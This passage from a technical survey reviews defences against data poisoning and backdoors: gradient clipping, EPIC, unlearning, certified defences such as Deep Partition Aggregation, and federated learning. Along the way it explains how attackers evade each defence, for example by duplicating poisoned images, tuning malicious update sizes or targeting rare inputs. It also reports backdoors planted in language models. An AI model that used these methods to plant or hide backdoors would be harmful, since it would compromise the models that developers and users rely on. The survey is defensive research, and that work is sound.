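The cancelling of gradients also explains why a targeted attack can escape. If the model learns the attacker's exception and still fits the clean data, the average clean gradient stays close to zero, and the poisoned gradients don't have to be large either. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in a backdoor attack. A network was retrained on pictures of clothing, 1% of which had a white square in the corner and the label "coat". The poisoned gradients were much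 larger than the clean ones at first, but the difference shrank as the network learned the trigger, so a method that examines gradients only at the end of training may miss the poisoned examples.

### Clipping every gradient and adding noise

Hong and colleagues propose limiting gradients throughout training. They use a method designed for differential privacy, which treats every sample alike. It first clips each gradient g to a maximum length C:

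clipped gradient = g × min(1, C / length of g)

Suppose a batch has 99 clean samples, each with a gradient of +0.5 in some direction, and one poisoned sample with a gradient of −60. The average is (49.5 − 60) / 100 = −0.105, so the single poisoned sample reverses the step. If each gradient is clipped to a maximum size of C = 1, the clean gradients stay the same and the poisoned one shrinks to −1. The average becomes (49.5 − 1) / 100 = +0.485, close to the +0.5 it would be without the poisoned sample.

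The method then adds random noise to the step to mask any small remaining differences. Enough noise gives a formal privacy guarantee, which also limits the effect of poisoned data, but Hong and colleagues focused on settings with too little noise for a meaningful guarantee.

Clipping limits the size of each sample's gradient but not the number of poisoned samples. If a batch has 60 clean samples and 40 poisoned ones, and their clipped gradients sum to 30 and −40 respectively, the total is −10 and the step again goes the wrong way. Clipping also has no effect on a poisoned gradient that is already shorter than the threshold C.

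Hong and colleagues tested indiscriminate attacks on a simple classifier trained to tell dresses from coats, with up to 40 poisoned samples per 100 clean ones. At the highest rate, randomly flipped labels reduced the undefended model's accuracy by 2.8%. With clipping, the drop was 1.1%. Clipping at one of the tighter limits made a stronger attack more harmful, increasing the drop from 17.8% to 21.7%. Adding noise did not help against either attack. Hong and colleagues call the stronger attack unrealistic, but its success shows that clipping works best against poison that does little harm even without it.

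Clipping and noise worked better against targeted attacks. They stopped an attack that used a single poisoned sample, and forced an attacker with several to add more. Yang and colleagues later tested the method against Gradient Matching on CIFAR-10, with 500 altered images (1% of the training data). The attack success rate fell from 45% to 2%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 94.95% to 80.71%.

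Yang and colleagues cite work in which Gradient Matching succeeded despite differential privacy, which is hard to reconcile with their own result of 2%. The difference may be due to the amount of clipping and noise, since a setting that preserves accuracy also weakens the defence. They also cite an adaptive attack in which the attacker takes account of gradients when designing the poison, so that limiting gradients no longer stops the attack. Goldblum and colleagues add that when a central server receives only data or updates with noise added for privacy, a participant can hide manipulation in the noise.

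### Altering images and simulating attacks

Data augmentation, a standard way to improve accuracy, means training on altered copies of the data, such as flipped or cropped photographs. It could also spoil poison that depends on exact pixel values, but ordinary augmentation is not enough. When Yang and colleagues flipped and cropped their training images at random, Gradient Matching still succeeded 45% of the time. The attacker allows for augmentation by including flipped and cropped copies when calculating the poison.

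Stronger forms of data augmentation blend two images or paste part of one into another. They disturb the poison more, because each poisoned image is mixed with a different image in every pass through the training data. Borgnia and colleagues claim in the title of a 2021 paper that strong augmentation "sanitizes" poisoning and backdoor attacks without a loss of accuracy. An attacker who knows the kind of blending could presumably account for it when computing the poison, as Gradient Matching does with flips, although random pairing makes the result harder to predict. Blending also suits text poorly, because averaging two sentences does not produce a sentence.

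A defender can also train on simulated poison, creating new poison during training and adding it to the batches so that the model becomes less sensitive to attacks of that kind. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, a light setting of this defence reduced the success rate of Gradient Matching from 25% to 4% and lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point. A heavy setting reduced the success rate to zero and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. (The undefended rate is lower here because they trained for 40 passes through the data instead of 200.)

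Training on simulated poison protects best against attacks that resemble it. When Yang and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by twice as much, 35% of attacks succeeded against the light setting, but the heavy setting still stopped them all. The method is also slow, because calculating poison for each batch takes much more computation than training on it. A run that normally took 15 minutes took about two hours.

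### Backdoors that the model learns too quickly

Two further methods use signs that appear while the model is learning. Anti-backdoor learning, a method from 2021, uses how quickly the network learns each sample. A network often learns poisoned samples before most clean ones, because a trigger that always comes with the same label is an easy clue. The defender trains briefly, sets aside the samples whose loss has fallen fastest, and then adjusts the parameters to increase the loss on them, which should break the link between trigger and label.

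Poisoned examples had low losses in Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, which suggests that the same signal exists in language models, but the researchers did not test anti-backdoor learning itself.

The method fails if the model learns the poison no faster than clean data. In the attacks by Qi and colleagues, the network has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image, which makes the trigger a less reliable clue and should slow down learning of the poison. Attacks without a trigger may also give no early signal, because they have no simple pattern to learn. Many clean samples are easy and their loss falls quickly too, so reversing training on everything set aside can damage ordinary performance.

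### Dropping samples with isolated gradients

Yang and colleagues' own method, EPIC, uses their finding that the few effective poisoned images develop unusual gradients before the attack takes hold. It works in five steps:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period, for example 10 to 30 passes through the data.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative samples, together making up 10–30% of the data, whose gradients best cover those of the rest.
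3. Assign every sample to the representative with the most similar gradient.
4. Drop each representative that has no other sample assigned to it.
5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few passes.

To save time, EPIC compares only the part of the gradient that comes from the network's last layer. In the longer training runs, it reduced the success rate of Gradient Matching from 45% to 1%, but it also lowered accuracy from 94.95% to 90.26%. It was less effective against Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor, whose success rate fell from 78.5% to 11.6% while accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.3%. When Yang and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an existing network, EPIC reduced an attack's success rate from 86% to 1% without reducing accuracy.

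The shorter runs allow a comparison of three methods on the same attack:

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images | Training time | Attack success with larger pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 15 min | 90% |
| Clipping and noise | 2% | 70.3% | 16 min | Not reported |
| Simulated poison, light | 4% | 91.5% | 1 h 53 min | 35% |
| Simulated poison, heavy | 0% | 88.0% | 2 h 26 min | 0% |
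| EPIC, light | 2.7% | 90.9% | 22 min | 10% |
| EPIC, medium | 1.3% | 89.0% | 19 min | 0% |

The main success rates come from 100 poisoned datasets with one target image each, so a difference of two or three percentage points may be chance. The differences in accuracy and training time are much clearer. EPIC and simulated poison protected the model about equally well, but EPIC took much less training time. The light setting of each method gave adequate protection against small pixel changes but not large ones, and a defender doesn't know in advance which to expect.

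Yang and colleagues proved that training with EPIC stays close to training on the full data if dropping samples changes the overall gradient only slightly. This result concerns ordinary performance and does not guarantee that an attack fails.

The EPIC paper does not test an attack designed against EPIC. Such an attack would need effective poisoned samples with gradients similar enough that none is isolated. The paper argues that producing them would take a great deal of computing and might weaken the poison, and that starting from similar photographs is not enough. An attacker could also try submitting each poisoned image twice. Identical images have identical gradients, so each would count as the other's neighbour, much as copies defeated the nearest-neighbour filter. Removing duplicates first would block exact copies, but only an experiment could show whether slightly different ones get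 through.

EPIC would need changes to work for pretraining a language model. It compares samples within a class, and ordinary text has no classes. It also makes many passes over the same samples, whereas a model in pretraining may see most documents only once. It would be more natural to try EPIC in fine-tuning, which uses smaller datasets and repeated passes.

### Repairing the model afterwards

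The simplest way to repair a poisoned model is to keep training it on clean data. This may not remove a backdoor, because clean data rarely contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues found that their command-running backdoors survived three stages of clean post-training, although Souly and colleagues found that further clean training gradually weakened one of their backdoors.

A developer who has identified the poisoned samples can try machine unlearning, which aims to produce the model that would have resulted without them. Retraining from scratch on the remaining data does this exactly. Approximate methods take less computation because they adjust the existing model, for example by reversing training on the poisoned samples or by training further on the remaining data.

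In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models and found that the methods failed to remove the effects of indiscriminate and targeted attacks, even with a relatively large computing budget. They warn that the usual tests of unlearning can give false confidence. A model may no longer show signs of having trained on a particular sample but still behave as the attacker intended, so a developer has to measure the attack success rate again after unlearning.

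Unlearning also depends on finding the poisoned samples first, so even a perfect method leaves the effect of any that the filter missed. Retraining on the cleaned data has the same limit, but it at least removes the influence of every sample the developer has found. For a large language model, retraining means paying for the whole training run again.

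## What resistance to poisoning can be proved?

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, can change a given result. Without such a proof, a defence that has survived every known attack may still fail against a new one.

A proof may cover a model's overall error or a single prediction. For a single prediction, it might guarantee that the model will still label a particular photograph "stop sign" if an attacker inserts or removes up to 20 training samples. This limit can differ between photographs. An attack may still be impossible when a defence fails to certify a prediction, because most of the proofs are conservative.

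A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. For example, a model that labels every photograph "stop sign" is immune to poisoning but useless. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any attack within the budget. This figure still has to be compared with a baseline, because a model that always gives the same answer has a certified accuracy of about 50% when there are two equally common classes.

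### Bounding the damage under a given filter

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) worked out how much harm any attacker could do to a model trained on filtered data. The attacker knows the clean data and the filter, and adds poisoned samples equal in number to a fraction ε of the clean samples. The defender discards every sample outside the filter's boundary and fits a linear classifier to the rest.

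The bound comes from comparing the trained model with any other model θ. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the data, so the trained model's total loss cannot be higher than that of θ. The total loss of θ, in turn, is at most its loss on the clean samples plus its loss on the worst poison that the filter accepts. It follows that

clean loss of the trained model ≤ clean loss of θ + ε × largest loss of θ on any accepted sample

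Suppose some choice of model parameters θ has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of at most 0.5 on any sample the filter accepts. Then 3% poison cannot raise the trained model's clean loss above 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.065. Every θ gives a bound of this kind, so Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ that gives the lowest one.

For the bound to hold, the dataset must be large enough for the loss on clean training data to be close to the loss on new data, and the clean samples that the filter discards must have little effect on the model. The loss function must also be convex, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. This rules out neural networks.

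Steinhardt and colleagues certified that, for a filter that knows the true class centres, 30% poison could not raise the test error above 7% on handwritten 1s and 7s, or above 10% on photographs of dogs and fish. The worst attack they found raised the error to 4%. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, and the bound was well above 23%, so a better attack might do more damage. A year later, Koh and colleagues raised the error to 29% with the same share of poison, although against somewhat different filters.

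Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the two image datasets against up to 5% poison when the filter had to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, their attack moved the estimated centres and raised the error on the digits to 40%, far above the 7% they had certified for a filter that knew the true centres.

Computing the bound requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing filters at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed model. The bound also limits only the average loss, which a targeted attack on one input hardly changes.

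### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certify individual predictions, and their method works with neural networks. It has three steps:

1. Assign each training sample to one of, say, 250 parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the sample itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder.
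2. Train a separate model on each part. Fix the order of the samples and the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Have all the models classify the input, and return the class with the most votes.

The rule in step 1 places each sample independently of the others, so each inserted or deleted sample changes only one part, and therefore at most one model and one vote. If the defender instead assigned samples to the parts in turn, a single inserted sample would shift all the later ones into different parts.

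At worst, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. Suppose 150 of the 250 models vote for "stop sign" and 80 for "speed limit". The lead is 70 votes, so after 35 changes the count could be 115 to 115. The method breaks ties by a fixed order of the classes. If "stop sign" wins ties, the prediction survives any 35 changes and an attacker needs at least 36. If "speed limit" wins ties, the prediction survives 34 changes, and 35 could overturn it. In general,

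changes survived = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

with one vote taken off the lead first if the runner-up wins ties.

Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered sample may fall into a different part. A certificate for 35 changes therefore covers only 17 altered samples.

The proof needs no assumption about what the poison looks like or how its labels were chosen. Copying a poisoned sample defeats a nearest-neighbour filter but does not help here, because identical samples all fall into the same part. The developer can also compute the certificate on data that may already contain poison. It then shows that the clean data would have produced the same prediction, as long as the two datasets differ by no more than the certified number of samples.

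The guarantee also covers backdoors, but only if the trigger does not work without poisoned training data, a condition that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) makes explicit. If models trained on clean data recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it, a small amount of poison cannot change that. But if a tennis ball in the picture already misleads such models, as in the experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues, the guarantee has no correct prediction to protect.

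### How much can it certify?

The last column of this table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Data | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
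| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| German traffic signs | 50 | About 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | About 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Handwritten digits are easy to learn from a few examples. A model trained on 20 of them is right only half the time, but 3,000 such models together are right 93% of the time. Half of the test images are guaranteed to be classified correctly even after about 500 changes to the training set of 60,000.

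CIFAR-10 is much harder. Nine changes are 0.018% of its 50,000 training images and cover only four altered images. Qi and colleagues needed 150 poisoned images for the backdoors that defeated SPECTRE. The vote is also only 70% accurate, compared with 92–95% for the ordinary networks in earlier experiments. The number of changes that can be certified is at most half the number of models. Using more models raises that limit, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced the number actually certified because each model had too little data to vote reliably.

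Guarantees are much stronger if the attacker can do less. Levine and Feizi also studied an attacker who can change labels but not images. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and needs labels only for its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate, and its predictions for half of the test images were guaranteed to withstand 392 changed labels. This defence suits a developer who trusts the images but not the annotators, and does not protect against someone who can submit new images.

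These figures assume that the attacker can use the whole budget against each test image separately. A single poisoned dataset usually cannot cause the maximum damage on every image at once, so the figures are more pessimistic for an indiscriminate attack than for a targeted one.

### Finite aggregation: using each sample more than once

Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that a poisoned sample always takes a vote from the winning class, but often it can't, because the model trained on it would have voted for another class anyway. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) account for this in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* by training several models on each sample.

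For example, instead of training 50 models on 50 separate parts of the data, the defender can cut the data into 500 parts and train 500 models on ten parts each. Every model still gets a fiftieth of the data, but each sample now reaches ten models. If all ten were voting for the winner, one poisoned sample could reduce the winner's lead by 20 votes out of 500, or 4%, the same as two votes out of 50. But if six were voting for the winner, three for the runner-up and one for a third class, the lead could shrink by only 6 × 2 + 1 = 13 votes, or 2.6%.

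An attacker can choose which parts to poison, so the certificate adds up the largest possible losses. If the votes are otherwise the same, it is never worse than the original certificate. Wang and colleagues report that certified accuracy rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on handwritten digits, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. The gains are modest for a method that multiplies the number of models. For comparison, Deep Partition Aggregation certifies just over 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 poisoned samples and about 34% against 20.

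### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the outcome of training. Private training is random, so the limit applies to probabilities. For any two datasets that differ in one sample, and any outcome,

probability with one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability with the other + δ

Here ε is the privacy setting, not the share of poisoned data, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ allows for a small probability of failure. The outcome can be anything, including "the trained model labels this photograph the way the attacker wants".

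To extend the limit to k changed samples, change them one at a time. With δ = 0, each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

Suppose the attacker's outcome has a probability of 1% with clean data, and ε = 1:

| Changed samples | Factor | Upper limit on the attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
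| 4 | 55 | 55% |
| 5 | 148 | None |
| 10 | About 22,000 | None |

With five or more changed samples, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which rules nothing out. With ε = 0.1, the limit stays below 100% for up to 46 samples, but such strong privacy requires much more noise in training. If δ is not zero, the chance of failure also grows with the number of changed samples.

The guarantee limits the attacker's chance of success as calculated before the training procedure draws its random noise. If that limit is 7.4%, about one training run in 14 could still produce a model that does what the attacker wants, and no one can tell from the guarantee whether a particular model is one of these.

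The factor e^(kε) holds for every private method, but a closer analysis of one method can give a better limit. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, list several attempts at this, including Liu and colleagues' (2023) tighter analysis of groups of samples for a common way of adding noise to random batches.

### Tracking every model that poisoning could produce

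Training hundreds of models is a large change to the training process. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, certify a single model instead, by calculating how far poisoning could have moved its parameters:

1. Start from the model's initial parameters.
2. For each batch, calculate the range of gradients that each sample could produce.
3. Assume that the attacker has changed up to n samples in the worst way allowed, and calculate the range of the resulting step.
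4. Widen the range of each parameter accordingly and go on to the next batch.
5. After training, certify a prediction if every model within the final ranges would make it.

This usually adds less than the time of one ordinary training run. The method's weakness is that steps 3 and 4 treat each parameter separately. The samples that do most harm to one parameter are rarely the worst for another, but the method assumes that the attacker does the most harm to all of them at once. The error builds up with every training step, so useful guarantees often require large batches or short training. On a toy problem with 128 samples and ten parameters, the final ranges were in total 22 times as wide as the exact ones.

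Sosnin and colleagues also tested the method on small neural networks. In one experiment, they retrained only the last layer of a network already trained on retinal scans, using batches of 6,000 scans. Half of each batch came from a new class that might be poisoned. The attacker had to mislabel at least 600 scans per batch, 20% of that class, before the guaranteed accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before retraining. Deep Partition Aggregation gave stronger guarantees than their method against changed labels on handwritten digits in every comparison, but it needed 3,000 models.

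Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid this build-up of error. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem, and give it to a general-purpose solver. The solver finds the most harmful attack possible and proves that none is worse. If it runs out of time, it still returns a valid bound, but the bound may not be exact.

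Exact certification is limited to small problems. The experiments used models with a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training samples. On a set of 100 samples, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only if the attacker changed fewer than six labels. Faster methods such as Abstract Gradient Training could certify none of the test predictions on these small datasets. Exact certification is therefore mainly useful for research, for instance to find where the faster methods lose precision. The guarantee also holds only for one set of initial parameters and one order of the data.

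### Random subsets and noise against backdoors

Bagging, another way to build a voting ensemble, trains each model on a random sample of the data. If 1% of the data is poisoned and each model gets 100 examples, about 37% of the models will have no poisoned examples. Older certificates count all the other models as compromised. This is too pessimistic if the attacker can make only small changes to each example, because random noise added before training can hide those changes.

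Rose and Oprea combine the two ideas. Their certificates depend on four limits: how many training samples the attacker can alter, how much each image can change, whether labels can change, and how much the attacker can alter the test input, where a trigger would appear. They use an f-divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to bound how far the attacker can shift the distribution of noisy training sets and test inputs, and with it the votes. If the shift is too small to close the gap between the two leading classes, the prediction is certified.

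Unlike the certificate from Deep Partition Aggregation, Rose and Oprea's covers every trigger up to a given size, including triggers that would mislead a clean model. They trained 10,000 models for handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. With 2% of the images of 1s and 7s poisoned, they certified an accuracy of over 45% against small clean-label backdoors, while an earlier method certified almost nothing once more than 0.5% were poisoned. This is a mathematical advance, but a model that always answered "1" would be certified on about half of those images.

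The allowed changes are also very small. In that test, the attacker could change each image by a distance of 1, roughly equivalent to turning one black pixel white. In a related test on all ten digits without a trigger, the advantage over plain bagging almost disappeared at a distance of 2. Adding noise to the labels improved on plain bagging only in problems with two classes.

Because the votes come from random samples, each certificate can be wrong, with a probability of up to 0.1% in these experiments. Wang and colleagues criticise random methods in general for this, because the errors accumulate as a deployed model makes more predictions. At 0.1%, a million certified predictions could include about 1,000 false certificates.

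### Why certificates stay small

Suppose a training set contains 20 photographs of a rare dog breed. A prediction certified against 20 deletions must stay the same when all 20 are removed, so it cannot depend on them. An attacker who can only add samples creates a similar problem. If 20 photographs have one label and 20 similar ones have another, either group could be the poison, and no training method can be right in both cases.

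A certified model has to ignore any group of samples small enough for an attacker to have added or removed. This lowers accuracy because, as Khaddaj and colleagues noted, many useful features are rare. A better proof would not remove this conflict, because if a model learns a feature from only 20 examples, an attacker who can add or remove 20 examples can change what it learns.

More generally, the lethal dose conjecture holds that if accurate prediction requires at least n clean samples, a training set of N samples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. For instance, if one sample in 1,000 is relevant to a certain input, a learner needs about 1,000 samples to get a relevant one. A training set of 50,000 then contains about 50 relevant samples, and an attacker can cancel them by adding about 50 that contradict them.

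According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), the conjecture implies that Deep Partition Aggregation and finite aggregation are optimal within a constant factor, provided that each model uses the most data-efficient learning method. Splitting N training samples into parts of n gives N/n models, and a clear majority vote among them can withstand a number of changes proportional to N/n. If the conjecture is correct, better ways of voting can bring only limited gains, and larger ones must come from models that learn from fewer samples. The results for changed labels fit this, because training first on unlabelled images made each model far more accurate with few labels.

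Learning theory sets a similar limit that has been proved. Hanneke and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who replaces a share η of the training samples to cause an error on one test input, which the learner does not know in advance. If some rule in the class being learned fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is proportional to

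η × VC dimension

The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible combination, which is 100 for a linear classifier with 99 features. If an attacker replaces 0.1% of such a classifier's training data, the unavoidable error is about 10%, up to a constant factor. This figure is for the hardest data for that class of rules, so a particular dataset may be easier. The result agrees with the lethal dose conjecture, because the number of clean samples needed for a given accuracy also grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

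None of the experiments in this section certified a large language model, and a rough calculation shows how difficult that would be. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to put a backdoor in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. To certify even a unanimous vote against 250 insertions, Deep Partition Aggregation would need at least 500 models. Each would train on about 520 million tokens, which at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. A fact that appeared in only 100 documents would reach at most 100 of the 500 models, too few for a majority.

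## Does federated learning protect a model from poisoned data?

In federated learning, data owners train the model themselves and send only the resulting changes to a server. This removes the central dataset as a target but gives every participant a direct way to alter the model. How well the method withstands poisoning depends mostly on how often the attacker's participants contribute and how the server limits them.

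### One round of federated averaging

The standard method, federated averaging, comes from a 2017 paper by Brendan McMahan and colleagues. A typical use is a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The server picks a random group of phones, perhaps 100 to 1,000 out of many millions, and sends them the current model.
2. Each phone trains the model a little further on what its owner has typed.
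3. Each phone sends back a client update, the difference between its new model and the one it received.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

The average usually gives more weight to clients with more data:

new model = old model + Σ (nᵢ / n) × updateᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of samples client i holds, and n is the total for all clients in the round. If a parameter starts at 2.0, and a client with 100 samples changes it to 2.4 while a client with 300 samples leaves it unchanged, the new value is 2.0 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 2.1.

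*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives efficiency and privacy, not protection against poisoning, as the reasons for building federated systems. Millions of devices share the work. Private messages never leave the phone, so the model can learn from text that differs a lot from anything public and that a company could not easily collect.

Companies were using federated learning by 2021. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and credit risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank.

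### Why it might protect a model

A federated model has no central dataset to tamper with, so an attacker has to poison it through the clients. Each client has little influence on the model. In a round with 100 equally weighted clients, each contributes 1% of the average update, and in a system with millions of phones, the server may never pick a particular phone. The server can also cap the size of each update so that no client counts for much more than the others.

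Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning is highly robust in practice, even with simple defences that need little computation, and that researchers have exaggerated the danger of poisoning. Their evidence covers only indiscriminate attacks.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues are far more pessimistic, but one of their results supports part of the argument. A malicious client that trained on poisoned data but otherwise followed the protocol could not plant a backdoor by taking part in a single round of training. The other clients' updates cancelled out most of its contribution, and the rest soon faded from the model.

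### An update can count for more than the data behind it

The server cannot check that an update came from honest training. Someone who controls a phone's software can change its data, its training procedure and the update it sends, and can do so differently in each round. Researchers call an attack on the update itself model poisoning, to distinguish it from data poisoning.

Plain averaging doesn't limit the size of an update, so such a client can send one large enough to reverse the step that all the honest clients would have produced, just as one unclipped gradient can reverse a training step. Honest training on one phone's data, even poisoned data, would rarely produce an update that large.

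Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this weakness to replace the shared model with one of their own, which performed normally except for a backdoor. They tested the attack on a word predictor trained on Reddit posts, treating each of about 80,000 users as a client and selecting 100 per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a particular word, for example to suggest a brand. When the server selected one malicious client in one round, the backdoor's success rate immediately rose to almost 100% and then gradually declined. Accuracy on other text did not suffer.

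An attacker who controls several clients has more chances to submit a poisoned update. An attacker with 8 clients, 0.01% of the total, achieved an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. If the server selected 100 clients per round, it would pick one of those eight about once every 100 rounds.

According to the paper's introduction, ordinary data poisoning needed 400 malicious clients for the same effect, but the results section gives 2.5% of clients, which would be about 2,000. Data poisoning therefore needed either 50 or 250 times as many clients as controlling the update did, depending on which figure is right. In a second test, on CIFAR-10 photographs divided among 100 clients, model poisoning with 1% of the clients achieved as much as data poisoning with 20%.

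### Secure aggregation hides the evidence

A server that received an update 100 times the normal size could reject it. But updates reveal private information, and researchers have reconstructed training samples from them. Many designs therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the client updates.

Clients add random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Suppose two clients want to report 3 and 5. They secretly agree on 40, which the first adds and the second subtracts, so the server receives 43 and −35. Neither figure reveals anything about the original value, but the sum is still 8. The full protocol does this for every parameter, among many clients, and can recover if some disconnect.

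Secure aggregation prevents the server from noticing an abnormal update or tracing it to the client that sent it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this makes their attack easier. The original protocol guarantees only privacy, so a client that departs from it can corrupt the sum, and the server cannot detect this.

In their view, giving up secure aggregation would not solve the problem. Federated learning is meant to benefit from people whose data differ, so honest updates vary widely and the server has to accept unusual ones. An attacker who knows how the server detects anomalies can also train the malicious model to look normal by that measure. Several of the detectors they tried failed against these attacks.

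### Limiting the size of updates

A year later, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested a simple countermeasure in which the server shortens every update longer than a limit M. This applies the gradient clipping described earlier to a client's whole update, and the server does not have to judge which clients are malicious.

Sun and colleagues used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, each acting as a client with about 100 images. The server selected 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. The attacker knew the limit on updates and kept the malicious ones within it. In the main test, one malicious client took part in every round, which corresponds to 3.3% of all clients being malicious.

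In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Limiting updates to a length of 3 largely stopped the attack and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 was not enough alone, but it worked much better when the server also added a little random noise to the model, though far too little for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Even without any defence, the attack was much less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

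Another important difference from the earlier test was that Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits, so these clients kept training the model to classify those digits correctly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had given the photographs with the backdoor feature only to the attacker.

The result also carries over less well to text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeats the experiment on digits, where limiting update length to 5 and adding noise reduced backdoor accuracy from about 88% to 16%. On Reddit comments, a limit of 10 still left it at 60–70% on three backdoor tasks. On tweets, a limit of 15 left it at about 43%, and adding noise reduced that to 35%. Update lengths depend on the model, so the limits are not comparable between models, and tighter ones might have helped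 on text.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, answered Sun and colleagues by choosing inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have. In one case, the attacker taught a CIFAR-10 classifier to label Southwest Airlines aircraft as trucks. The dataset contains many aircraft but none in that airline's colours. In another, the model learned to read 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. A third backdoor made a classifier label positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

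Wang and colleagues report that an attacker who controls 0.5–1% of the clients can plant a backdoor. Their five tasks had 200 to 80,000 clients, of which 10 to 100 took part in each round. They tested defences on three of the tasks, with one malicious client in every tenth round. An attacker who controlled the client's update and carefully tuned its size evaded every defence tested, including limits on update size and weak added noise. An attacker who could only poison the client's training data also evaded the size limit, by adding the backdoor gradually over many rounds.

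The attack weakened when some honest clients had the same rare examples with correct labels, but it remained fairly strong even when those clients held half of the examples. Wang and colleagues do not claim that it defeats every possible defence.

### Why the two results differ

The title of the 2019 paper asks whether one can really backdoor federated learning, and the subtitle of the 2020 paper answers yes. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, show that both sets of results can be right. They compared common inputs with rare ones, and an attacker who appears once with one who appears in every round:

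| Attack | Backdoor on common inputs | Backdoor on rare inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no size limit | Works, but honest clients soon undo it | Works, and lasted at least 200 rounds on digits |
| One round, with a size limit | Fails | Fails |
| Every round, with a size limit | Stays below 10% | Reaches 50% after 75 rounds on digits and 500 on photographs |

Limiting the size of each client's update slows an attacker but doesn't limit the total change they can make over many rounds. With 30 clients per round and a limit of 3, one client can move the model by at most 3/30 = 0.1 per round. Over 100 rounds, that can add up to 10 if no other updates counteract it. Honest clients' updates do counteract it in every round on common inputs, but honest clients have little or no data that would correct the model on rare ones.

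Many backdoors with an artificial trigger belong to the second kind. Lycklama and colleagues added a pixel pattern to common inputs, which turned them into pictures that no honest client has. Backdoor accuracy under the size limit then rose by more than 85% on digits and 25% on photographs.

The limit has to be close to the length of honest updates, which shrinks during training. Lycklama and colleagues set it at 1.5 times the median length in each round, because a minority of clients cannot move the median far by reporting false lengths. This worked well until the attacker controlled a large share of the clients in a round. In tests on digits, the backdoor on common inputs almost always failed when up to 6.6% of clients were malicious, but succeeded more than half the time when 26.7% were.

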